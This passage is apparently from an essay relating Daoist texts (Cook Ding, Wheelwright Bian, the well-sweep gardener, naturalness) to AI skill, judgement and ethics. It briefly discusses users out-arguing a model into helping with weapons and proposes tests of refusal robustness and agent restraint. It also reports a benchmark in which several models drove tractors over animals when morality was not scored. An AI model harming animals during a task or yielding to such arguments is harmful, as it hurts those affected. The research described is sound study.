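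The passage on debates even gives an AI model a reason to maintain a refusal. If winning a debate does not make someone right, then a user who out-argues the model has not shown that it should help him make a nerve agent. A model that doubts its own reasoning should also doubt a clever stranger's, particularly when nobody can undo the result of acting on it.

Refusing can do harm too. A nurse who asks about fatal doses of a painkiller may be trying to prevent one, and a system that treats her as a poisoner repeats the marquis's mistake. Firm refusals should therefore be few and limited to acts where wrongly helping is far worse than wrongly refusing. Even a short list of refusals is a set of fixed rules, as a Daoist could object, but developers can treat it as a precaution and revise it between versions of the model, without letting the model change it during a conversation.

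Rewarding a model for saying "it depends" about funerals could also weaken its refusals, since both depend on the same parameters. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model, only one of them on such examples, and then giving both the same moral arguments for helping with a weapon. If the copy trained on those examples gave in more often, the training would have weakened its refusals.

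## Skill that outruns rules

Many readers look to the *Zhuangzi*'s stories about craftsmen for advice on how to act when one distrusts fixed moral rules. The Association for Asian Studies' *The Wheelwright and the Butcher* treats these stories as an answer to the Confucians, because the craftsmen build a good life on a skill practised over a lifetime instead of on learning and ritual, as the Confucians did. Readers have drawn three claims from the stories: that nobody can fully put a skill into words, that skill needs a body, and that skilled action is a model for living well. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

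### Four craftsmen

In chapter 3 of the *Zhuangzi*, Cook Ding cuts up an ox for Lord Wenhui as rhythmically as if he were dancing. When the lord admires his skill, Ding replies, "What I care about is the Way, which goes beyond skill" (translation from *Selection from the Zhuangzi*). As a beginner he saw only the ox. After three years he no longer saw it whole, and now he works "by spirit" without using his eyes. His knife slips through the gaps between the joints without touching a tendon. A mediocre cook hacks and needs a new knife every month, while a good cook cuts and needs one every year. Ding's knife is still sharp after nineteen years and thousands of oxen.

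When Cook Ding comes to a complicated place in the ox, he warns himself to be careful, slows down and barely moves the knife until the meat falls apart. Translators disagree about whether the expert cook goes back to looking carefully at this point or looks even less. In *Selection from the Zhuangzi* he keeps his eyes on his work, but in the version that Schwitzgebel quotes in *The Unskilled Zhuangzi*, his seeing "comes to a complete halt". In both versions he notices the difficulty in time, which is part of his skill.

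In chapter 13 of the *Zhuangzi*, Duke Huan is reading the words of dead sages when a wheelwright named Bian tells him the words are only dregs. The duke threatens to kill him unless he can explain himself, so Bian describes his trade. In James Legge's translation (*The Way of Heaven*, Chinese Text Project), he says that gentle strokes are pleasant but make a weak wheel, while violent ones are tiring and leave joints that don't fit. The right stroke is somewhere in between, but Bian can't describe it or teach it to his son, so he is still making wheels in his seventieth year.

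Bian's conclusion is too strong. Wheelwrights did train successors, mostly by working alongside them, and somebody presumably trained Bian. His experience shows that explaining a skill is not enough to pass it on, but it doesn't show that the skill must die with its owner. Words also can't be mere dregs if his own story is worth reading.

Woodworker Qing and the swimmer both appear in chapter 19, which Legge called *The Full Understanding of Life*. Qing carves a bell stand so fine that people take it for the work of spirits. He prepares by fasting. After three days he has stopped thinking about rewards and rank, after five about praise, blame and his own ability, and after seven he has forgotten his body. Then he goes into the forest to look for a tree in which he can already see the bell stand. If he doesn't find one, he gives up the job. Qing talks at length about attention but doesn't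 mention practice. Elsewhere in the chapter, Confucius explains why attention matters. An archer shoots well when the prize is a piece of earthenware, grows nervous when it is a brass buckle, and shoots as if blind when it is gold.

In the Zhuangzi, Confucius sees a man swimming in a cataract too violent for fish or turtles, assumes that he wants to drown himself, and sends disciples to rescue him. The man comes out singing. He denies having any special method. He grew up by the water, goes down with the whirlpool and comes up with it, and doesn't know how he does it. "Follow the water" is a fair summary of what he does, but memorising it would not have saved a disciple from drowning. Such ease takes practice, as it did for a hunchback in the same chapter who catches cicadas on the end of a rod as easily as picking them up by hand. He first trained for months, balancing two pellets, then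 three, then five.

### Abilities nobody wrote down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) to criticize the AI of his day, which researchers were trying to build from explicit facts and hand-written rules. He argued that experts do not work from rules, and that adding more rules would not help. Someone has to know when each rule applies, and a rule for that would need another rule. *Mind over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, uses driving as an example. A learner may change gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver responds to the feel of the car and the road.

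Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, but trained networks have acquired abilities that nobody wrote down, including translation and conversation. An excerpt from *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, a collection edited by Anna Greenspan, Bogna Konior, Benjamin Bratton and Amy Ireland, links Ding's effortless action to "bottom-up trends in machine learning" (Big Think, 2025). The excerpt does not develop the comparison, but Ding and a network are alike in one respect. Both improve by working through many cases, without producing a set of instructions for what they have learned.

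Bian could not pass his skill on to his son, but anyone who has the file of numbers that makes up a trained network can copy its whole skill without explanation. Language models also learn first from text, which Bian despised, and only later from practice that a program or a person can score.

Whether an AI can learn a skill seems to depend more on whether the results can be scored than on whether anyone can put the skill into words. Strong players of the board game Go often can't explain why a move feels right, yet Google's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Every game of Go has a winner, so AlphaGo could practise against itself and learn from each result. A eulogy has no such result to show whether it was right for the family who heard it, so that kind of judgement is harder to train.

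A skill can be easy to check even when nobody can put it into words. Chapter 19 of the *Zhuangzi* praises an artisan named Chui, who made more exact circles by hand than he could have with a compass. A Mohist would ask how anyone knew this, since the obvious way to check a circle is with a compass. Much AI model testing works the same way, by comparing outputs with an outside standard.

### Does skill need a body?

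Alex Lo draws on the story of Bian, who feels the right stroke in his hand, in *How Taoist teachings can expose the hype and pretensions of artificial intelligence*, a 2020 column for the South China Morning Post. Lo describes intelligence in the *Zhuangzi* as a mixture of practical experience and bodily skill that ties people to their surroundings, and argues that computers cannot capture it, "perhaps even in principle". Dreyfus took a similar position in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He accepted that neural networks did not depend on rules, but doubted that, without human needs and a body like ours, they would generalise as people do.

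This is plainly wrong as a claim about all skill, because trained networks now translate between languages without a body. It is more plausible for making wheels, but Bian's hand feels pressure and vibration, and sensors can measure both. For the claim to hold "in principle", it would have to be true that no machine could ever make good use of such signals, and nothing in Bian's story supports that.

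Driving is a better test, since it was one of the Dreyfus brothers' own examples. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and according to its own analyses they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. Emergencies have been harder for driverless cars, and in 2023 San Francisco's fire department complained that the cars were getting in the way of its crews. A car that misjudges such a scene is like a cook who cuts beautifully but doesn't notice a tangled joint until his knife is in it. The comparison is an inference, but it suggests that recognising an unusual situation can be harder than performing well in a familiar one. Driving also leaves open whether machines can master manual skills, because a cook cutting up an ox has no lanes or signs to follow.

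A machine could also perform perfectly and still lack some kind of human understanding. Song reports that many Chinese philosophers doubt that machine intelligence will ever exceed human intelligence. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so anyone who still holds this view is probably thinking of something other than performance.

Robin Wang's chapter *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?* (2021) applies ancient Daoist philosophy to the challenges AI poses now that it is part of everyday life. Wang's essay *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (2026) takes up a line from chapter 41 of the *Laozi*, "The bright Dao appears dim", and argues that AI systems exist to remove ambiguity and sharpen predictions. People can hesitate, leave a meaning open, or sense that an explanation would spoil what it explains. Wang calls this "dim knowing" and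 holds that machines cannot choose to dim themselves.

The part of the argument about humans is attractive. A doctor who senses that a frightened patient has heard enough for one day knows something she could not learn from a complete list of risks. But the description of AI is out of date. Developers can reward a model for admitting doubt, asking a question or holding back an answer, and current chatbots do all of these to some extent. Wang could reply that the model only does what it learned to do and has not chosen anything. But people also learn tact, usually from parents who correct them. Wang would therefore need an account of choice that includes the doctor's restraint and excludes the model's, and pointing out that the doctor has a body would not obviously provide one.

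### Skill as a way to live

After listening to Ding, Lord Wenhui says he has learned how to care for life. Graham, Hansen and Philip Ivanhoe all made skilled, spontaneous action central to the *Zhuangzi*'s positive vision. Schwitzgebel disagrees, because nearly all the praise of skill comes from outside the Inner Chapters. Within them, a weasel that leaps about catching mice dies in a trap, while a yak that can't catch a single mouse is praised for being big. A dog that is good at catching rats ends up on a leash. Ding's talent had already brought him to a king's attention, which was dangerous. Schwitzgebel suggests the knife may be a better model than the cook, since it lasts by passing through empty spaces and doing almost nothing.

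Schwitzgebel admits that this is perhaps not the most natural reading. It also depends on treating the Inner Chapters as a unit, which Klein disputes. But the reading makes it harder to claim that the book recommends expertise as such.

Ding's kind of confidence is also hard to earn in work where mistakes are hard to see. If he hacked, his blade would be blunt within a month. A badly cut wheel comes apart, and a swimmer who misjudges the current can drown. But someone who advises a friend to leave her husband may never learn whether it was good advice. People who practise for years without such feedback can become very confident without improving their judgment.

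This bears on how companies try to give AI models good judgement. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) introduces a document that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The document replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially dangerous cases, such as requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic worries that models learn the wrong lesson from narrow rules. A model trained to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when that wouldn't help them, might learn to care more about covering itself than about helping.

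The resemblance between Anthropic's approach and Daoist skill is an inference, and only partial. Anthropic shares the *Zhuangzi*'s suspicion that rules fail in unforeseen cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly contrasts a law, which may simply tell people to do something, with a *dao*, which shows them how. But an explanation is still made of words, and Wheelwright Bian would have dismissed the constitution as he dismissed the duke's book. Cook Ding explains his skill only after he has cut up the ox. If a model acquires anything like his judgement, it does so by practising on cases, with the constitution as a teacher's guide. A method that begins with written reasons is closer to Confucian education than to the skill of the swimmer, who can't say how he swims.

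The firm rules are even less like Ding, who slows down at a difficult joint but always finds a way through. Qing is closer, because he is willing to give up a commission, but he decides after looking at the trees, whereas a firm rule settles the answer before the user gives any reasons.

The constitution also generally ranks safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, above Claude's other ethical judgements. Anthropic does this because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Nobody supervises Ding in this way, but he can show that his knife has stayed sharp for nineteen years. No AI model has a comparable record in ethics, and it is hard to say what would count as one, so the ranking is sensible for now.

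### A butcher and a robber

The obvious objection to taking skill as a model is that it has no moral direction of its own. A torturer could learn where the joints are as well as Ding does. Ding himself butchers animals, yet his lord takes this as a lesson in caring for life. The story may be partly satirical, since it presents a butcher's work to a ruler as if it were a court dance.

In a blunter passage in Chapter 10, a follower asks the notorious Robber Zhi whether robbers, too, have a *dao*. Zhi answers that they certainly do. Guessing what is hidden in a house takes wisdom, going in first takes courage, and coming out last shows a sense of duty. A good robber also has to know whether the job can succeed, and has to share the loot fairly.

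Blong (2026), in *Connecting Robber Zhi with Zhuangzian Primitivism*, reads the chapter as satire on moral teaching. Householders lock their chests against thieves, but a great thief carries off the whole chest and hopes the locks will hold. In 481 BCE Tian Chengzi had the ruler of Qi killed and took over the state, along with the laws meant to protect it. On this reading, the satire targets people who trust codes, and it gives Daoists a partial answer to the objection, because a thief can use rules as easily as skills. The same could happen with AI, though this is an inference. Anyone who seized control of an AI company would also get its training methods and could rewrite the constitution.

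That answer shows only that rules are no safer. A pickpocket also works with the grain of things, since he waits until his victim's attention is elsewhere and moves through the gap, as Ding's knife does. This counts against a further reply Daoists might make, that true skill goes with the grain and robbery goes against it. Chapter 8 criticizes Zhi on another ground, counting him among people who ruined their own nature for something outside it. He died for profit, just as the much-admired Bo Yi died for fame. This criticism condemns robbery for what it does to the robber and leaves out the people he robbed.

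Han and Jung (2023) look for the ethics of Ding's performance in its relation to a purpose, which is more promising. A story in chapter 19 shows how far skill alone can go. Dongye Ji drives his horses in perfect lines and circles, and Duke Zhuang orders a hundred circuits. A bystander correctly predicts that the horses will break down, because they are exhausted and Ji is still urging them on. A better driver would have stopped, which would also have been kind. But skill and kindness coincide here only because Ji needs the horses, and Zhi has no such need of the people he robs.

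An AI agent needs the same skill to find weaknesses in a hospital's computer systems whether it works for the hospital or for someone trying to extort money from it. A high score on a test of that skill is therefore no evidence that the agent will leave other people's systems alone. Its developers have to test that separately, for example by leaving a weakness open in a system the agent has no permission to enter.

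## The well-sweep story and the mechanical mind

A gardener in chapter 12 of the *Zhuangzi* is as proud of refusing to use a well-sweep as the book's craftsmen are of what they can do with simple tools. The phrase "mechanical mind" comes from his speech, and D'Ambrosio cites him in a critique of AI.

### The gardener's refusal

Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, is returning from the southern state of Chu when he sees an old man watering a vegetable garden. The man has dug a tunnel down to the water in a well. He climbs in with a jar, carries it out full and empties it over the soil, which is a lot of work for little water. Zigong tells him about the well-sweep, a machine that can water a hundred fields in a day. It is a wooden lever, heavy at the back and light at the front, so the weight does most of the lifting.

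The gardener flushes with anger and then laughs. His answer, which he learned from his teacher, is a causal chain. It runs as follows in the translation by Zhou (2019), in *Mechanical Metaphors in Early Chinese Thought*:

1. Where there are mechanical devices, there are bound to be mechanical affairs.
2. Where there are mechanical affairs, there are bound to be mechanical minds.
3. A mechanical mind spoils a person's "pure whiteness", or original simplicity.
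4. Without that simplicity, spirit and life are unsettled.
5. The *dao* does not stay where spirit and life are unsettled.

He adds that he knows about such machines but would be ashamed to use one.

The gardener does not explain the first two steps of his argument. Teschner and Tomasi (2009), in *Technological Paradigm in Ancient Taoism*, suggest that machines bring worry because people come to depend on them, and that machines encourage people to think only about means and ends. For example, a man with a well-sweep has to maintain it, and may start to wonder why he has only one garden when he could water a hundred fields.

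The five-step chain is plausible as a tendency, but "bound to" is a much stronger claim. If each step held four times out of five, the whole chain would hold only about one time in three. The gardener also uses a jar, which saves labour compared with cupped hands. Teschner and Tomasi ask whether he would give up ploughs and carriages too, and find no clear criterion in the text.

### Confucius has the last word

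The story continues after the gardener's refusal, where many retellings stop. He mocks the followers of Confucius for copying the sages and singing sad songs to win fame. Zigong is badly shaken. Confucius had taught him to get the biggest result from the least effort, and now he has met a man who cares nothing for profit, cunning or the world's opinion. He reports all this to Confucius.

Translators disagree about whether Confucius then praises the gardener or dismisses him. In Watson's version, the gardener is a "bogus practitioner" of the arts of Mr. Chaos, who attends to what is inside him and neglects what is outside. In Graham's version, he is a genuine follower of that tradition, and Confucius doubts that he and Zigong are fit to understand it. The Chinese word that Watson translates as "bogus", *jia*, can mean "false" or "to borrow".

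Mr. Chaos, or Hundun, is an emperor in chapter 7 who has no eyes, ears, nose or mouth. Two friends repay his kindness by boring the seven missing holes, one a day, and on the seventh day Hundun dies. Graham takes him to represent the world before anyone divided it up. A true follower of Hundun would be right not to use the lever.

Teschner and Tomasi follow Watson in taking Confucius to mean that a wiser person could use the machine and keep his simplicity, without machine worries or machine thoughts. If so, the story contradicts the second step of the gardener's chain. This reading is close to Lu's view that technique does harm only when cut off from the *dao*. Villaver and Mandane (2023), in *The Zhuangist Primitivist Attitude Towards Technology*, prefer Graham's reading but acknowledge the other. The wording alone cannot settle which is right, and neither can Confucius's role in the book,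 since he is sometimes criticized there and sometimes, as in the seabird story, voices the book's views. Anyone who quotes the gardener against AI should mention that the story may present him as a fake.

### Machines, motives and tricks

Villaver and Mandane read the story as a rejection of technology and connect it with the primitivist chapters. In chapter 9, the horse trainer Bo Le kills more than half of his horses by training them, while potters and carpenters force clay and wood into unnatural shapes. Chapters 9 and 10 also condemn "fondness for knowledge", much as the gardener scorns learned imitators of the sages.

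The connection is weak, because breaking horses is not much like lifting water with a lever. Graham thought that the primitivists were mainly attacking moralism, ritual, logic-chopping and luxury, not useful devices. Villaver and Mandane also qualify their reading, allowing that the gardener could accept technology that let him keep living simply. They use his attitude to derive two questions about any technology: whether it preserves or destroys the self, and whether it preserves or destroys the natural environment. They mention AI only in passing, as a technology that might one day get out of control.

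Graham took the gardener's objection as a metaphor for a person's spiritual state. *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi* (Krajewska 2012) defends a literal reading. The ancient Chinese regarded the heart, *xin*, as the organ of both thought and feeling. In Krajewska's account, a person with a "machine heart" sees nature only as something to exploit. But people can have that attitude without machines. A landlord who owned no well-sweep could still see a river only as a source of rent. Krajewska's reading therefore needs evidence that machines produce the attitude, or at least make it worse.

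For Teschner and Tomasi, the problem is thinking about means without ever reconsidering the end. They compare the gardener's complaint with a story about the logician Huizi, who smashes some enormous gourds because they are too heavy to use as containers and too big to use as dippers. Zhuang Zhou asks why he didn't float down the river on them, a use Huizi missed because he had decided in advance what gourds were for.

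Zhou's reading has the firmest support because it depends on how writers of the period used the word *ji*. It could mean a crossbow trigger or a machine, and it had overtones of subtlety and danger. A mechanical mind was therefore a crafty mind, good at tricks. The idea of a mind that works like clockwork belongs to early modern Europe. James Legge's Victorian translation, reprinted in *Text of Confucianism Part 01*, already rendered the phrase as "a scheming mind". In another ancient version of the story, Deng Xi, who was notorious for verbal trickery, takes Zigong's place as the man recommending the lever.

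Zhou also shows that the gardener was arguing against common opinion. The *Huainanzi*, a collection from the second century BCE, lists the well-sweep with ploughs and axes among the inventions that made life easier and more productive. The *Mozi* praises boats and carts because they cost little and bring great benefit. A Mohist would have told the gardener to use the well-sweep, and might have asked whether people were going hungry because he watered by hand.

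### Did China have its own kind of technology?

In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), the philosopher Yuk Hui argues that technology, in the sense used by certain European philosophers, never existed in China. China had tools, but in his view different cultures have understood their tools through different pictures of the universe. In Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humans, while in Chinese myth, Shennong, an ancient leader whom people later worshipped, teaches farming and medicine out of kindness, without having to rebel.

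Hui's term for this is *cosmotechnics*, "the unification between the cosmic order and the moral order through technical activities". Traditional Chinese medicine is an example because it describes both the body and the cosmos in terms such as yin and yang. In e-flux's *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui contrasts this view with the belief that technology is the same human activity everywhere. If there are many kinds of cosmotechnics, modern technology is only one of them, and China need not simply copy it.

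Crespín Perales (2021), in *La encrucijada de la filosofía humanística de la tecnología*, objects that Hui treats East and West as two uniform blocs and so repeats an old Western fantasy about Asia. The article also compares Hui's project with a 1942 Tokyo symposium on "overcoming modernity" that served Japanese ultranationalism. Hui has denied that cosmotechnics is a form of nationalism. *Technology After Hegemony*, a review of a later book by Hui in the Los Angeles Review of Books, similarly asks how the project can avoid new stereotypes about cultures.

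The first of these objections is strong, and the well-sweep illustrates it. Chinese writers disagreed about the lever, so there was no single Chinese attitude for a modern philosophy to recover. Zigong's case for the well-sweep also closely resembles a passage in the *Mechanical Problems*, a Greek work from Aristotle's school, which describes machines as devices that let a small force move a great weight. Zhou does find that the Greek author wanted to explain why a lever works, while the Chinese writers were interested in how machines could serve human action, and this difference partly supports Hui.

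Hui's approach is more convincing on a small scale. The review retells an anecdote about a workshop on web standards, where a European programmer proposed arranging all objects like a family tree. Chinese and Japanese participants pointed out that their languages have separate words for relatives on the mother's and the father's side. The programmer had built one culture's categories into a supposedly neutral format. Still, adding a few labels to the same software could fix the problem, and that is far from creating a different kind of technology.

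### The automaton that winked

The gardener in the well-sweep story would have objected to the machine described in the *Liezi*, a later Daoist classic. A craftsman named Yan Shi presents King Mu of Zhou with a figure that walks, sings and dances so well that the king takes it for a man. At the end of the show it winks at the king's concubines. The king is about to have Yan Shi executed when Yan Shi, terrified, takes the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. It has a full set of artificial organs, and when the king removes the heart it cannot speak, without the liver it cannot see, and without the kidneys it cannot walk.

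The delighted king asks whether human skill can equal that of nature, and takes the figure home. The story then turns to two famous craftsmen. Lu Ban has built a ladder for scaling city walls, and Mo Di has made a wooden bird that flies. Both think nobody can do better until their pupils tell them about Yan Shi. After that, neither dares to boast of his skill again.

Nobody in the story worries about mechanical minds, so Daoist texts were not uniformly hostile to machines. But the story is weak evidence that Daoists welcomed them. The present *Liezi* probably dates from around 300 CE or later, and the scholar Ji Xianlin argued that the tale came from a Buddhist story translated into Chinese in 285. The same book also contains a passage mocking a craftsman who spent three years carving a single jade leaf, on the grounds that very few plants would have leaves if nature worked at that speed.

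### Does AI weaken skills?

The gardener is partly predicting how tools change their users, and researchers can test the early steps in his chain of reasoning. Applying that reasoning to AI is an inference.

The clearest medical evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, but in only 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomized, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

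Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. They were not significantly faster either. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who let the assistant write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have done better because they were keener to learn.

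A chatbot's design also affects how much students learn. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. An ordinary chatbot raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam without it, they scored 17% lower than classmates who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly lower exam scores. GPT-4 is now old, but a better model could make copying answers even more tempting.

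Three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 had different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, with the largest gains among stronger students. That is more than a year of typical progress there, and would move an average student to about the 60th percentile.

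In *One Click Away* (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The learning platform Khan Academy produced small gains with an AI tutor, similar to its gains without one. Students rarely used the tutor, so the trial is weak evidence of what regular use would do.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial with 30 instructors at an American university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

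The gain in Sierra Leone shows that AI does not inevitably weaken its users' skills. Teachers led the sessions there, which may have kept students working, but the trials also differed in age group, country and measure of success. A trial that varied only the teacher's role would test that explanation better.

### Does AI make people scheme?

If Zhou is right about *ji*, the prediction to test is that machines make people more calculating in their dealings with others. The gardener did not fear loss of skill, which is a separate effect, since a doctor can miss more adenomas or a student can fail algebra without becoming crafty or dishonest.

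Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In one experiment, people earned more money for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do the reporting and told it only how far to favour profit over accuracy, so they could cheat without stating a false number. Between 12% and 16% of them were honest.

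This supports the step from devices to "mechanical affairs", since the machine created a new and easier way to cheat. It gives much less support to the step from affairs to minds, because the experiment measured only what people did in one sitting, and they may have been just as honest afterwards as before. The remedy may also be simple, because far more people stayed honest when they had to give the machine explicit rules for reporting.

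Surveys have a different weakness. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 office and professional workers about 936 times they had used AI. People who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking. But these are the workers' own accounts of single tasks, and checking a reliable tool less may be good judgement.

A test of character would have to last longer. Researchers could give half of a large group an AI assistant for a year, then take it away and see whether the two halves differed in keeping promises, returning money paid to them by mistake, or helping when there was nothing to gain. They could also ask about each person's conduct among friends and colleagues who did not know which half that person had been in. Even then, a difference would show only that users had changed on average, not that every user had acquired a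 mechanical mind.

No such trial could measure "pure whiteness" or detect whether the *dao* had left anyone. The gardener might not care about the result anyway. He said he would be ashamed to use the lever, and people can be ashamed of a shortcut that does them no harm. A poet may refuse to let AI write her wedding vows even if her spouse would never notice and her own writing would not suffer.

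## Naturalness and the value of non-human things

The gardener refused the well-sweep to preserve his own simplicity, not to protect the well or the soil. Other Daoist passages, about what people do to animals and trees, draw on the idea of naturalness, or being "self-so".

### What naturalness asks for

In chapter 25 of the *Laozi*, people model themselves on the earth, the earth on heaven, heaven on the *dao*, and the *dao* on naturalness. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the line means that the *dao* is not modelled on anything else, so naturalness is not a further power above it. In chapter 64, the sage helps along the naturalness of the "ten thousand things", a standard Chinese phrase for everything that exists. This naturalness belongs to the things themselves, so a helper has to start from what they already tend to do. Giving a bean plant a pole helps it in this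 sense because the plant already tends to climb, while wiring a young pine into the shape of a crane does not help it do anything it tends to do.

The natural order of the *Laozi* includes even kings and gods, so a village can be as natural as an empty mountain. But naturalness excludes self-serving desire, so it does not permit people to do whatever they like, and chapter 44 praises those who know when to stop.

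### Straw dogs

According to chapter 5 of the *Laozi*, Heaven and Earth are "not humane", in the translation *The daoist view*, and regard all things as straw dogs, which is also how the sage regards people. In chapter 14 of the *Zhuangzi*, people wrap these dogs in embroidered cloth before a sacrifice and trample or burn them afterwards. They do not hate the dogs, which are just no longer needed.

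The third-century commentator Wang Bi explained the line by saying that nature does not grow grass for the sake of animals, although animals eat it. On this reading, no creature exists for another's use, and human beings have no special claim on the rest. The Heaven of chapter 5 is impartial because it cares for nothing. The Mohists also thought Heaven was impartial, but they believed it cared for everyone.

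That removes one reason for putting people first, but it gives no reason to protect anything. A factory owner who poured acid into a river and cared about neither the fish nor the villagers downstream would also be impartial.

### Horses, a tree and the sea

The stories in the *Zhuangzi* come closer to concern for particular creatures. In one, well-meaning friends kill Hundun by boring holes in him. Goldin (2005), in *Why Daoism Is Not Environmentalism*, attributes his death to their inability to see the world from any point of view but their own, and reads the story as a warning that nature will die if people carve it in their own image.

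Chapter 9 of the *Zhuangzi* (*Horses's Hoofs*, Chinese Text Project) begins with horses left to themselves, which tread on frost, keep out the wind with their hair, eat grass and drink water. Bo Le brands, clips and tethers them, and two or three in ten die. He then subjects them to hunger, thirst, forced galloping, the bit and the whip, and by then more than half are dead. The writer accuses rulers of the same mistake. The horses stand partly for the ruler's subjects, but the comparison works only if readers already think it is bad for horses to die like this.

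In chapter 4 of the *Zhuangzi*, a carpenter walks past a huge oak at a village shrine because its timber is worthless. The tree appears to him in a dream and says that people tear the branches off fruit trees because those trees are useful. It asks what business one thing has judging another. But uselessness doesn't reliably protect a thing. In chapter 20, Zhuang Zhou sees a tree that has survived because nobody wants its wood, then stays with a friend who spares the goose that can cackle and kills the one that can't.

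The lord of the sea in chapter 17 of the *Zhuangzi* compares himself to "a small stone or a small tree on a great hill" in the Chinese Text Project's translation. He says that nothing is noble or base from the standpoint of the *dao*, though each thing thinks itself noble and others base. On this view, humans' belief in their own importance would be a bias that other things share. But the speech does not explain how to weigh harm to fish against a fisherman's livelihood.

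### Does this make an environmental ethic?

Goldin doubts that the *Zhuangzi* is concerned with ecology, since it never discusses pollution, extinction or soil erosion. In one story, Zhuang Zhou is stalking a strange magpie with a crossbow when he notices that the magpie is hunting a mantis, which is hunting a cicada. He exclaims that creatures are tied to one another and runs off, and a watchman takes him for a poacher. He spends the next three months unhappy because he forgot his own safety, which suggests that the story isn't a lesson in ecology, though it looks like one. Goldin also rejects the belief that ancient people lived in harmony with nature. He thinks they did less damage only because they lacked the technology to do more.

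*Is Green the New Red?* (2013) calls Goldin's article mistitled because it focuses so narrowly on one philosopher. Nelson's *Responding with Dao* gives a fuller reply, pointing out that some ancient writers did notice environmental damage. Mencius, for example, described a mountain that people had stripped of its trees. The example is weak, because Mencius was a Confucian and used the mountain as an image of a ruined character. Nelson's better argument is that nobody should expect policies from such old books, but they can still teach an "ethics of encounter", in which people respond to each thing as it is instead of asking only what it is for. This seems right, since old ideas can apply to new things, as the Mohists' arguments against war apply to missiles.

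A more serious objection is that if everything follows the *dao*, so does a factory that empties dye into a river. D'Ambrosio (2013), in *Rethinking environmental issues in a Daoist context*, argues that the *dao* is inseparable from everything in the world, including humans, so people cannot use it as a "nature" to guide how they should behave.

In some passages, however, people can depart from the *dao*. In chapter 53 of the *Laozi*, the great *dao* is level and easy, but people prefer side paths. In chapter 17 of the *Zhuangzi*, the ox's four feet come from Heaven, and the rope through its nose comes from human beings. That distinction would be grounds for condemning the factory, but also for condemning ploughing with oxen.

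D'Ambrosio's own answer is more promising. He thinks Daoists have much to offer environmentalism because they had no concept of "nature", and he looks instead at how they thought about tools, profit and the use of things. On this approach, the factory owner's mistake is wanting more than enough, so we don't have to decide whether factories are natural. The approach offers less guidance about a poor family that produces equally dirty smoke by burning coal to keep warm.

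### How AI models treat animals

The oak's complaint raises the question of whether an AI system should give weight to animals and ecosystems even when no person benefits. Researchers have begun testing how current models behave in such cases. The tests are not based on Daoism, and the comparisons with it here are inferences.

*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) asked 31 AI models environmental survey questions and found that many answered more progressively than the average German respondent. Results on animals are more mixed. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) showed earlier models 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models classed 86% of them as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong.

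*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models acted when directing tractors that harvested corn. When an animal blocked the route, a model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a little extra fuel. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. One version of the instructions listed moral conduct among the things being scored, without mentioning animals, and the other left morality out.

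| Model | Animals driven over, morality scored | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra harvested the most corn while killing only three animals in 712 encounters, so sparing animals did not require a smaller harvest. This restraint was easily weakened, however. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's kill rate from about 4% to 39%. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones. Treating the farm as a game may have made them less careful with animals in general, but it would not explain this difference. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models spared farm animals partly because they were property. If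 so, the boars were killed because they were of no use to an owner, like the goose in the Zhuangzi that couldn't cackle.

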